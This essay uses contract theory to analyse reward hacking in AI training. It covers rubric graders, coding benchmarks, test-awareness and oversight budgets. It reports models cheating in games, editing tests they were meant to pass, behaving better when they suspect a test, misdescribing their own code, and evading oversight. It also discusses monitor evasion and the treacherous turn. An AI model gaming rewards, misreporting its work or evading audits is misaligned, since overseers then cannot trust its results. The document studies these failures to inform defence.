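Researchers are more likely to find where a problem has moved if they ask where they would move it if they were the agent. Carrillo and colleagues looked at costs because reporting false costs is the obvious way to offset revenue on a tax return. They also point out that firms might later avoid customers who report their purchases, or produce less. The corrected returns could not show either response.

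There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers look for settings where they expect to find gaming, as Hong and colleagues did when they chose lightly inspected work. A striking shift also makes a more interesting paper than no shift. In their review of earlier work on pay for performance, Hong and colleagues found mixed results and mostly weak evidence that workers gave up quality for quantity. The cases below show that shifts happen and can be large, but the council can't use them to estimate how likely one is on its road.

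| Case | Measured gain | Observed shift | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax notices in Ecuador | Firms that raised revenue added 93 cents per dollar of the stated gap | Reported costs rose by 96 cents per extra dollar of revenue | About $2 million more tax and little change in reported profit |
| Speed bonuses in China | Output rose by 16 percent | The defect rate rose by 72 percent, with a clear rise only among flat-wage workers | More sound products, but unknown effect on profit |
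| Nursing home ratings in the US | Published scores improved in Lu's study, with no general improvement in *Does Information Matter?* | Unpublished care got worse in Lu's study but improved overall in Werner's | Disputed |
| Guaranteed road audits in Indonesia | Missing spending fell from 27.7 to 19.2 percent | Officials' relatives got more of the jobs | About $245 gained per village, before any cost of family hiring |
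| Procurement audits in Chile | Not measured | Auctions lost 7 to 9 points of spending at the audit cut-offs, mostly to direct contracts | Less competition, and higher prices for some goods |
| Air monitoring every sixth day in the US | Pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days | No clear move to other days | Slightly cleaner air one day in six, and a misleading record |

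## A model of AI systems trained on incomplete evaluation

A developer who trains an AI system to write software faces much the same problem as the council. Tests can show that a program runs, but they may miss that it is insecure or impossible to maintain. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The evaluator can be a person, a set of tests, or a reward model, which is a second AI system that predicts human ratings.

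### A reward signal in place of pay

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the rule used to score an AI system to an incomplete contract. The developer is the principal, the system is the agent, and the reward takes the place of pay. The hidden action is whatever the system does to earn its score. A developer can often record every step, but a long task has too many steps to check, and the record may not show why the system took them.

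Rewards have gaps for many of the same reasons that contracts do. Designers overlook some things, and others are too costly or too hard to score. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

Some lessons from contract theory also apply to AI systems. A self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if its designers can't score how well it accommodates other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss the economists' solution of selling the whole business to the agent, who then keeps all the returns. The equivalent would be giving an AI system the developer's true objective. A rough substitute, for a system that labels photographs on a social network, is to base its reward on the network's wider results, such as its revenue and any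 bad publicity.

Social norms fill gaps in human contracts, but they don't fill gaps in a robot's reward function. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path, while a worker paid by the box will walk around it because she expects blame or a deduction if she breaks it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that AI systems will need some similar way to consult social norms. This could help prevent side effects that the employer didn't foresee, such as the broken vase.

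### Where the comparison fails

The reward in AI training is a number, and Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) point out in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that raising it need not cost money and that it has no upper limit. A developer could therefore use the council's scheme of measuring one road in eight at eight times the pay without straining its budget, although rare, large rewards make training noisier.

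An AI system's punishment is also not limited by its wealth, since it has none. Something like limited liability can still arise. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), the agent's losses stop when its process ends, but the principal's continue. Similarly, an assistant that drives a user away with terrible advice loses only the rest of the conversation.

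The biggest difference is that training changes what a system tends to do, whereas pay leaves a contractor's preferences alone. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes an AI's goals as generalisations from its training data, rewards, prompts and environment. A system with exactly the developer's goals would need no incentives, but one that learned from a faulty reward may keep faulty aims in later work that nobody scores. Auditing that work will change the system's behaviour only if the developer acts on the results, for example by retraining the system, or if the system has learned to respond to the prospect of an audit.

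Bergemann and colleagues therefore treat the system's aims and abilities as unknown. They assume that a capable system can fail a test on purpose, while a weak one can't pass by pretending. In one of their models, a developer tests a system before deciding what to let it do. If more capable systems have less biased aims, she does as well as if she knew everything about the system. But the test is useless if their aims are more biased, and the best she can do is set the same limits for every system.

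### Objectives that leave something out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned that a system whose objective omits some variables will often push those variables to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned this into a theorem, which they first presented in 2020, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021).

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so she can't have unlimited amounts of everything. She gives a robot an objective that covers only J of the L attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that objective.

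One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the amounts start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the system pursues only revenue and engagement. The total first rises, reaching 20 when all four amounts equal 5. If the system continues, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1.

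Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This need not be a disaster if the lowest value is tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the person's utility can fall below any level. First, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be bounded (and closed), so that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad.

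For example, let a road's surface s₁ and drainage s₂ satisfy s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0, and let U = −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂). If both start at zero, utility is −2. Moving one unit from drainage to the surface lowers utility to −3.1, moving three lowers it to −20.1, and moving more lowers it without limit. But if U = s₁ + s₂, such moves leave utility unchanged, and the theorem doesn't apply.

They propose two remedies. The robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain, or the person could keep updating the objective. If the robot may waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If it gives up omitted attributes only to improve the ones in its objective, she can reward the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use, and change the list before the robot has gone too far. In the content example, revenue and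 engagement are the right attributes to reward until all four amounts reach 5. Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state, because at each step the robot trades only between the most and the least valuable attributes at the margin and holds the rest constant.

In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee objected that the results depend heavily on the assumption that utility and resource use rise with every attribute. Another pointed out that choosing the right attributes requires knowing the true utility function, in which case the person could just give it to the robot. Holding attributes constant can also do harm. If a nearby tree is growing and its height isn't in the objective, the robot will have to keep cutting it back.

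Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study how much information a fixed objective must contain to be safe. They prove that the number of bits is at least

(1/a)·KL(v, u)

Here a is the best average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one chosen outcome, v is the lowest acceptable value, u is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. If v is 0.5, u is 0.01 and a is one in a million, the bound is only 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. But Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be prohibitive, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

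The model assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about similar ones. An extension lets the agent generalise within known groups of outcomes. The paper suggests limiting the agent's capabilities or continually updating its objective, and proves that limiting capabilities can produce better results than having no useful AI.

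### Effective weights and the distortion index

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI training. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of the work has N dimensions, with N at least 2.
2. The evaluation has only K dimensions, with K less than N.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent's total effort is limited.
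5. If the agent can combine T tools, N is at least T + α·T(T − 1)/2, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact in a way that matters.

The principal puts a weight wᵢ on each dimension. Effort improves quality at a diminishing rate. The agent behaves as if it were maximising the same sum with different weights:

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for an evaluated dimension

(1 − λ)wᵢ for an unevaluated one

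The evaluation gives dimension i a positive reward weight rᵢ. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the agent acts on the evaluation rather than on aims it shares with the principal. The three-task road example is a case of this model, with true weights and reward weights of 1 and λ = 0.8.

Proposition 1 states that the agent puts less effort into unevaluated dimensions than the principal would want, provided that every dimension gets some effort, and that the principal is worse off than if the agent had divided the same effort ideally. To prove this, Wang and Huang divide each dimension's effective weight by its true weight. This ratio is 1 − λ for every unevaluated dimension and larger for every evaluated one, so the agent shifts effort towards the evaluated dimensions.

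Wang and Huang call this ratio the distortion index, Dᵢ. For instance, raters may find it hard to tell an unwelcome correct answer from a pleasing wrong one, so a reward model trained on their ratings gives pleasing answers too much weight. The index for user satisfaction is then high, and they predict flattery. They also predict padded answers if longer ones tend to score better.

They propose calculating the index before deployment. Software can work out how much a reward model's score changes with each dimension, experts can estimate the true weights, and comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation gives λ. This might help find problems, but like Budde's congruity index, it covers only the dimensions someone has listed.

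Contrary to another claim by Wang and Huang, a measured dimension doesn't always get too much effort when its index is above 1, because the other indices also affect how much effort it gets. If the road's surface has a reward weight of 2 and its base a weight of 20, the surface has an index of 1.8, but the contractor spends only 1.19 weeks on it instead of the ideal 4.

### A single score can be enough

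Wang and Huang attribute the distortion to K being less than N, but their effective weights also assume that unevaluated dimensions don't affect the reward at all. A single score can depend on every dimension. If the council pays the contractor on the sum of his results for surface, base and drainage, he spends four weeks on each, and there is no distortion even though he receives one number for three dimensions.

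They answer a similar objection by arguing that one score can guide the agent in only one direction, leaving all the others uncontrolled. But one direction is enough if it is the one the principal wants, as Gibbons and Budde showed for ordinary contracts.

Perfect scores are rare, so this objection doesn't make reward hacking less of a practical problem. A substitute reward is hackable if some change in behaviour raises it while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a result that Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022. If the system can vary its behaviour slightly in every direction, the only unhackable rewards are those that rate all behaviour equally and those that rank it exactly as the true reward does. If the system has only a finite number of ways to behave, other unhackable rewards exist under mild conditions. Even if a reward is hackable,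 training may not find the harmful change.

### More tools and thinner coverage

Proposition 2 concerns systems that use many tools, such as a web browser and a code editor. Suppose a fifth of all pairs of tools interact in a way that matters. By the fifth axiom, work with 10 tools has at least 19 dimensions, and work with 100 tools has at least 1,090. If the developer adds one check for each tool, the checks cover at most 53 percent of the dimensions with 10 tools and at most 9 percent with 100.

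In general, coverage tends to zero if evaluating each dimension uses at least a fixed amount of the evaluation budget and that budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang expect this to be the usual case, because connecting a new tool takes about the same effort each time, while testing it with all existing tools takes more effort as their number grows. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also warns that fixed tests cannot cover all interactions open to an AI agent.

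But Wang and Huang go further in part (c) of the proposition and conclude that distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a given level of coverage. This conclusion requires distortion to fall as coverage grows. They cite Proposition 1 to support that requirement, but Proposition 1 only compares the agent's effort with the ideal at one level of coverage.

The three-task example shows how the step can fail. When the council measures only the surface, the total is 3.23. If it also measures the base, with a reward weight of 20, the contractor spends 11.2 of his 12 weeks there and the total falls to 0.06. Any reward weight above 1.75 makes the second measure harmful. (The logarithms in this example break a minor assumption, that no effort means zero quality. Square roots satisfy it, and the total still falls, from 4.67 to 3.71.)

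Careful weighting doesn't always solve the problem. If drainage matters three times as much as the other tasks and the council rewards each measured task at its true weight, measuring the base as well as the surface lowers the total from 6.34 to 6.11.

Adding tools can even reduce the distortion in each unevaluated dimension. Suppose all dimensions matter equally, with the same logarithms and weights as in the three-task example. With 10 tools and 19 dimensions, each unevaluated dimension gets 68 percent less effort than it should. With 100 tools and 1,090 dimensions, it gets 27 percent less. The agent still gives every unevaluated dimension a weight of 0.2, but there are now so many that it spends a smaller share of its effort on the evaluated ones. The total loss grows because there are more dimensions, but the average loss per dimension falls.

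A real system might care far less than the modeled one about a thousand side effects that nobody taught it about. That fear seems reasonable, but it concerns the system's aims, which the model assumes stay the same as tools are added.

### Counting dimensions

Wang and Huang accept that the number of dimensions depends on how an analyst divides up quality, but say this doesn't affect their results qualitatively as long as K is less than N. It does affect any figure for coverage, since an analyst with 100 tools could count "the tools work together" as one dimension or as 4,950, one for each pair. A single test of a finished program can catch faults in many pairs at once, so checking more pairs need not take more work. Coverage of 9 percent may be quite good if the evaluated dimensions account for most of what the principal cares about.

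They also acknowledge that correlated dimensions weaken the distortion, since careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. In the three-task example with surface and base measured, leaving drainage unmeasured causes a loss of 0.68 relative to the ideal. If two weeks on the base did as much for drainage as one week on drainage itself, the loss would fall to 0.09. Correlation helps only when the dimensions improve together, not when a better surface means more soil in the ditch.

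### An agent that weakens its own evaluation

Wang and Huang conjecture that a capable enough agent will use some of its resources to reduce what the evaluation covers, for example by producing work that is hard to assess. Ordinary work is worth more to the agent until its capability passes some threshold, after which diminishing returns make manipulation more attractive. Just past the threshold, an increase in the agent's capability could leave the principal worse off, which they call a capability trap. They connect the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong.

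They say they haven't proved this. Depending on how manipulation works, its benefit might overtake that of work at one level of capability and fall behind again at another. They also assume that evaluation never covers more as the agent becomes more capable, reasoning that complex work is harder to assess. Better evaluators could offset that, at least for a time.

The conjecture also depends on the agent gaining from manipulation. In the model behind Proposition 1, the agent would lose by weakening the evaluation, because every evaluated dimension earns it extra reward. The contractor's payoff, for example, is 4.16 when the council measures all three tasks and 2.36 when it measures only the surface. The gain would have to come from something else, such as a high score for bad work. Such gains exist, and Marklund and colleagues mention coding agents that changed the tests they were supposed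 to pass. But Wang and Huang assume how the gain grows with capability rather than deriving it from their model.

### Wider coverage or better aims?

Wang and Huang also claim that wider coverage and better internalised aims are complements, each raising the value of the other. They give no proof. They write the claim as

∂²L/∂κ∂λ > 0

where L is the principal's loss and κ is the share of dimensions without evaluation. But a positive sign means the opposite. It says that reducing κ helps more when λ is high, which is when the agent's own aims are worse. The two would then be substitutes.

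In the three-task example, measurement and the contractor's own concern for the work are substitutes. Measuring the base as well as the surface adds 1.13 to the total when λ is 0.95, 0.25 when it is 0.8, and only 0.02 when it is 0.5. The gain shrinks because a contractor who already cares about the base needs little extra incentive to work on it. A developer who believed the two were complements might spend most on new checks for the systems that need them least.

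Bergemann and colleagues find a different complementarity. In one of their models, reducing a system's average bias is worth more when the developer knows the bias more precisely, and knowing it more precisely is worth more when the average bias is smaller.

More verification can also have side effects across the economy. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models firms whose AI agents divide their computing capacity between useful work and a score that the owners don't value. The agents' objectives include both profit and the score. If every firm spends more on verification, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which gives the agents more incentive to pursue the score again. This partly offsets the benefit of verification, so more of it doesn't necessarily make people better off. Pinter finds that it can make them better off if firms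 pay for it by buying slightly less AI capacity.

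## What happened when AI developers added more checks

Wang and Huang's model predicts that an AI system will neglect whatever its evaluation leaves out. Several research teams have trained systems on long lists of checks and compared the results with measures not used in the training.

Earlier work tried to repair a single score. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that training a language model against a reward model helps only up to a point. After that, its answers score lower on a second reward model that stands in for true quality. Other researchers combined several reward models into an ensemble, or removed the advantage that reward models often give longer answers. In 2024, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

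More recent work often uses a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria for each question. A rubric for a medical question might include recommending urgent care, mentioning a drug interaction and suggesting drinking water. A second AI model, the grader, marks which criteria the answer meets. The reward is usually the share of criteria met, with some counting more than others.

### Better graders and incomplete rubrics

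In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and science questions, once with a cheap grader and once with a stronger, more expensive one. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies checked the small model's answers against the same rubrics. The panel's verdicts never affected the reward, much as the village road measurements by Olken's engineers didn't affect anyone's pay.

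With the cheap grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39 percent of newly credited criteria early in training and 65 percent by the end. In science, the share rose from 63 to 75 percent. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that did only one of the two things a criterion required. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the system trained with the weak grader improved until training step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The system trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

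But even a perfect grader can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical system trained with the strong grader to the same system before training. The panel favoured the trained system on 85.8 percent of questions when it applied the rubric, but favoured the untrained system on 78.4 percent when it judged the answers without one.

On seven-point scales, the trained system's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for concision. The answers also contained more incorrect claims, so the panel was probably objecting to more than their length. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9 percent penalised errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing what an answer should contain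 is much easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong.

They did not test whether changing that balance would solve the problem, and they ran each version of the training only once. The better grader still helped, cutting the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

### Changing how the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the damage in medicine to adding the criteria together. In its experiments, an AI model scored a small model's answers in two ways. "Coverage" is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on criteria written by physicians and not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

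| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with answers about 40 percent shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score after reading all the criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The model trained on the sum wrote about 10,900 characters when the whole prompt was "My baby has a fever". It failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

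The researchers could see the incentive for this before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore increase its reward by dropping the advice and mentioning something else.

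Under the all-or-nothing rule, a group of criteria earns credit only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose a group has three criteria worth one point each. If the points are simply added, meeting one more criterion always adds one point. Under the group rule, it adds, on average, three points times the chance that the answer meets the other two. That is 0.27 points if the answer meets each of the others 30 percent of the time, and 2.43 points if it meets each 90 percent of the time. Doing one job well therefore raises the return on the others, as in the contract that audits the ditches only if the surface is good.

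Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The rewritten groups did slightly better. They also had failure clauses, which cancel a group's credit when there is a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care. A single overall score worked about as well, which fits the earlier point that one number can reflect many dimensions.

Every version in the table still gave less appropriate answers than the untrained model. Credit from different groups still adds up, so padding still raises the score. Under the sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. The researchers could not explain the exception, but it shows that training on a rubric doesn't always lower quality that the rubric doesn't measure.

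### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a training method similar to a random audit in *Rubric Dropout*. At each step, they left a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria out of the reward. This doesn't change which answers earn more on average, so a risk-neutral contractor would ignore it, but it does add noise to the training.

Suppose one answer beats the others by four points on a single criterion, and another beats them by one point on each of four. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, both answers lead by two points on average, but the standard deviation is two points for the first and one for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra noise makes models slower to learn tricks that depend on a single criterion, though they call this an intuition and not an established mechanism.

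They tested the method on models of three sizes and used a stronger grader to track quality. For the largest model, leaving out half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine. The model's best score during training hardly changed. Its science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method. In medicine, leaving out 60 percent of the criteria produced slightly worse scores than leaving out none.

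Near-duplicate criteria weakened the effect, because one copy could keep rewarding a trick while the other was left out. Leaving out similar criteria together worked better. Leaving out criteria doesn't save money on grading, since the grader still reads the whole rubric at once. A fault that no criterion covers is never checked, just as drainage is never checked when the council chooses between measuring the surface and the base.

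Other researchers are working on the rubrics and graders themselves. *RubricArmor* proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a grader to see when a system began to exploit them.

### Shortcuts planted in games

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues planted opportunities to cheat in text versions of games such as Wordle and Battleship. A model could, for example, open a file containing the answer, exploit a bug in the game's code or read its opponent's private instructions. Software recorded whether it did.

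Twelve models played 21 games under the same conditions. The share of three-game runs with any cheating, averaged over four kinds of shortcut, ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. How often a model took one shortcut poorly predicted how often it took another. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent of runs but opened the answer file in 10 percent.

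Roth and colleagues separately tested five models, which generally cheated more as the games got harder, for instance when the number of Wordle guesses was cut from six to two. The models cheated less as the researchers hid the answer file more thoroughly. Two models opened the file only when the instructions gave its location, and then they always did. Forbidding cheating reduced it but did not end it. In runs of ten games, models that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

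Some of these cases may have been innocent. The standard instructions did not forbid opening other files, so a model might have been exploring. The method also counts only the shortcuts that researchers planted, so it would miss any way of cheating that they had not thought of.

### From passing tests to acceptable code

Coding benchmarks show how much a narrow measure can leave out. SWE-bench Verified gives AI systems real software problems and checks whether their changes pass a set of tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four software maintainers to review 296 changes written by AI systems from 2024 and 2025. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four did not know who had written each one.

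The reviewers also rejected some human work, accepting only 68 percent of a sample of changes that the projects had adopted. After adjusting for this, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, some broke other code and some did not fix the problem. The AI systems had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human programmer normally would, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't produce acceptable work.

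*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition that tests whether a maintainer would accept a code change. It checks whether the change works, breaks nothing, passes the project's automatic style checks, has meaningful tests of its own, touches only what it needs to, and is well written. Some criteria are blocking, so a change that fails any of them scores zero.

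In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly wrote code that printed warnings correctly but could go wrong if someone later changed where warnings were sent. A test of the program's current behavior would not reveal this.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43 percent more blocking criteria than the previous version. Some test thoroughness, such as whether a system told about a bug in one place also fixes it elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6 percent on the previous version to 45.5 percent, while Kimi K3's fell from 44.2 to 17.7 percent. SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth among the eight models compared.

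The new criteria don't fully explain the lower scores, because the tasks also got bigger. The model solutions change 67 percent more files than before. The scores suggest that older tests missed faults, but because they come from a benchmark and not from training, they don't show how training systems to meet these criteria would affect the qualities that remain unmeasured.

### Audits that a system can recognise

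The deterrence condition for random audits assumes that the agent can't tell which jobs will be audited. So for an AI system, audited and unaudited runs must look alike in everything the system can observe, including its instructions, tools and files.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, an audit announced this clearly would find only about a fifth of the cheating Fable 5.2 does without the line.

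Developers report some evidence of this kind in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether the model treated a situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 did so in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

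cheema's complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell how far to adjust the other results. A model might behave better when it suspects a test, or it might take a harmful action because it believes that nothing is real.

Even an imperfect clue to which runs are audited can make random audits much less effective. Suppose a developer audits one run in eight, and tidy files appear in 90 percent of audited runs and 10 percent of the others. When the files are untidy, the chance of an audit is only one in 64. To raise that chance back to one in eight, the developer would have to audit 56 percent of all runs.

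It would be easier to remove the clue. The developer could record real work and randomly choose which runs to audit only after they finish, so nothing in a run could depend on the choice. This doesn't help if a certain type of work is never audited and the system can recognise it. It also comes too late to prevent damage done during the run. If developers train a system against the monitor that checks it, the system may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of avoiding it.

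### What a fixed oversight budget buys

Suppose a developer's AI agent does 10,000 programming jobs a month. A known security flaw appears in 10 percent of them and costs $100 each time. A fault that nobody has thought of appears in 2 percent and costs $500. About once a month, the agent deletes a customer's live data, which costs $100,000. Each problem therefore costs $100,000 a month on average, and the developer has $20,000 a month to spend on oversight.

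An automatic check could look for the security flaw in every job, at $2 a job. If it catches 80 percent of the flaws in time to fix them, it prevents $80,000 of damage, but it does nothing about the other two problems.

The same money would pay for 100 human reviews at $200 each. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the security flaws and half of the unforeseen faults in the jobs they review, they directly prevent only about $1,300 of damage. But they can also find faults that aren't on a list. Each review has a 1 percent chance of revealing the unforeseen fault, so 100 reviews have a 63 percent chance of revealing it. Once the fault is known, an automatic check that caught 80 percent of cases would prevent $80,000 of damage every month.

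The developer could instead limit what the agent may do, for example by having it work on a copy of the data until a person approves the changes. Suppose this takes the whole budget, delays work worth $30,000 and cuts the cost of a deletion to $1,000. It would then save $69,000.

| Use of $20,000 a month | Known flaw | Unforeseen fault | Deleted data | Saving in the first month, before the $20,000 |
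|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check on every job | Catches 80 percent | No effect | No effect | $80,000 |
| 100 reviews by people | Catches 80 percent in reviewed jobs | 63 percent chance of discovery | Almost no effect | $1,300 |
| Limits on access to data | No effect | Helps only if the harm involves live data | Cuts the loss by 99 percent | $69,000 |

Reviews are the only option here likely to find the unforeseen fault, but a developer who looked only at the last column would never pay for them. Early reviews are the most useful. The first fifty have a 39 percent chance of finding the fault, and the next fifty add 24 percentage points. This is a reason to spend at least part of the budget on reviews.

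Reviews are poor at finding rare disasters. If people review 100 out of 10,000 jobs, they have a 1 percent chance of seeing a disaster that happens in one of them. A limit can contain such a disaster even if nobody has imagined how it would happen, as long as the limit covers the route the harm takes. In the earlier worst-case calculations, each unmeasured harm lowered the guarantee by the largest amount it could reach, so a limit that halves that amount raises the guarantee even if nobody measures the harm.

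The prices in this example are invented, but real prices also vary widely. The strong grader that Yang and colleagues used costs about 20 times as much as their cheap one, so they ran the cheap grader on every answer and the strong one only at intervals. The maintainers behind FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each task, enough time for 20 two-hour reviews. Spending that long on detailed criteria is worthwhile only if developers can reuse them many times.

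*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built or studied them. Some systems made scientific discoveries, while others exploited gaps in their rewards or got around restrictions, including human oversight of a physical task. The accounts suggest that unforeseen behaviour is common enough to justify some open-ended review. They can't show how much of it reviewers miss, because the collection includes only cases that somebody noticed.

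### How greater capability changes the comparison

A more capable system may gain less from cheating because it can do more of the work honestly. The results from Roth and colleagues support this, since models cheated more on harder games. But a more capable system can also find shortcuts that a weaker one would miss, and models cheated more when shortcuts were easier for them to find. The twelve models showed no simple relationship between capability and cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won most often without cheating and Gemma 4 31B won least often, yet both cheated in about 9 percent of runs. GLM-5.1 won without cheating almost as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6 but cheated in 26 percent of runs.

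Cheating may become harder to detect. On peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. At first, peralice thought the grader had flagged some honest runs by mistake, but a closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had falsely described the numbers in its own code. A reviewer who relied on those descriptions would have missed the cheating.

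In the budget example, suppose a reviewer's chance of noticing the unforeseen fault falls from 50 to 10 percent. The chance that 100 reviews reveal it then falls from 63 to 18 percent, and the developer would need about 500 reviews, costing $100,000, to get back to 63 percent. Better AI graders could offset some of this loss, as the strong grader did for Mahmoud and colleagues, but only for faults they have been told to look for or can recognise without a list.

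The possible harm also grows as developers trust more capable systems with more valuable work and wider access. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Limits become more valuable as the possible harm grows, but a capable system may find ways around them. Suppose a deletion could now cost $1 million, and the agent gets around the limit one time in 20. The limit still prevents about $949,000 of expected damage a month, but the remaining loss rises from $1,000 to about $51,000. The developer could reduce that loss further by removing all the agent's access to live data, but someone else would then have to do the jobs that need it.
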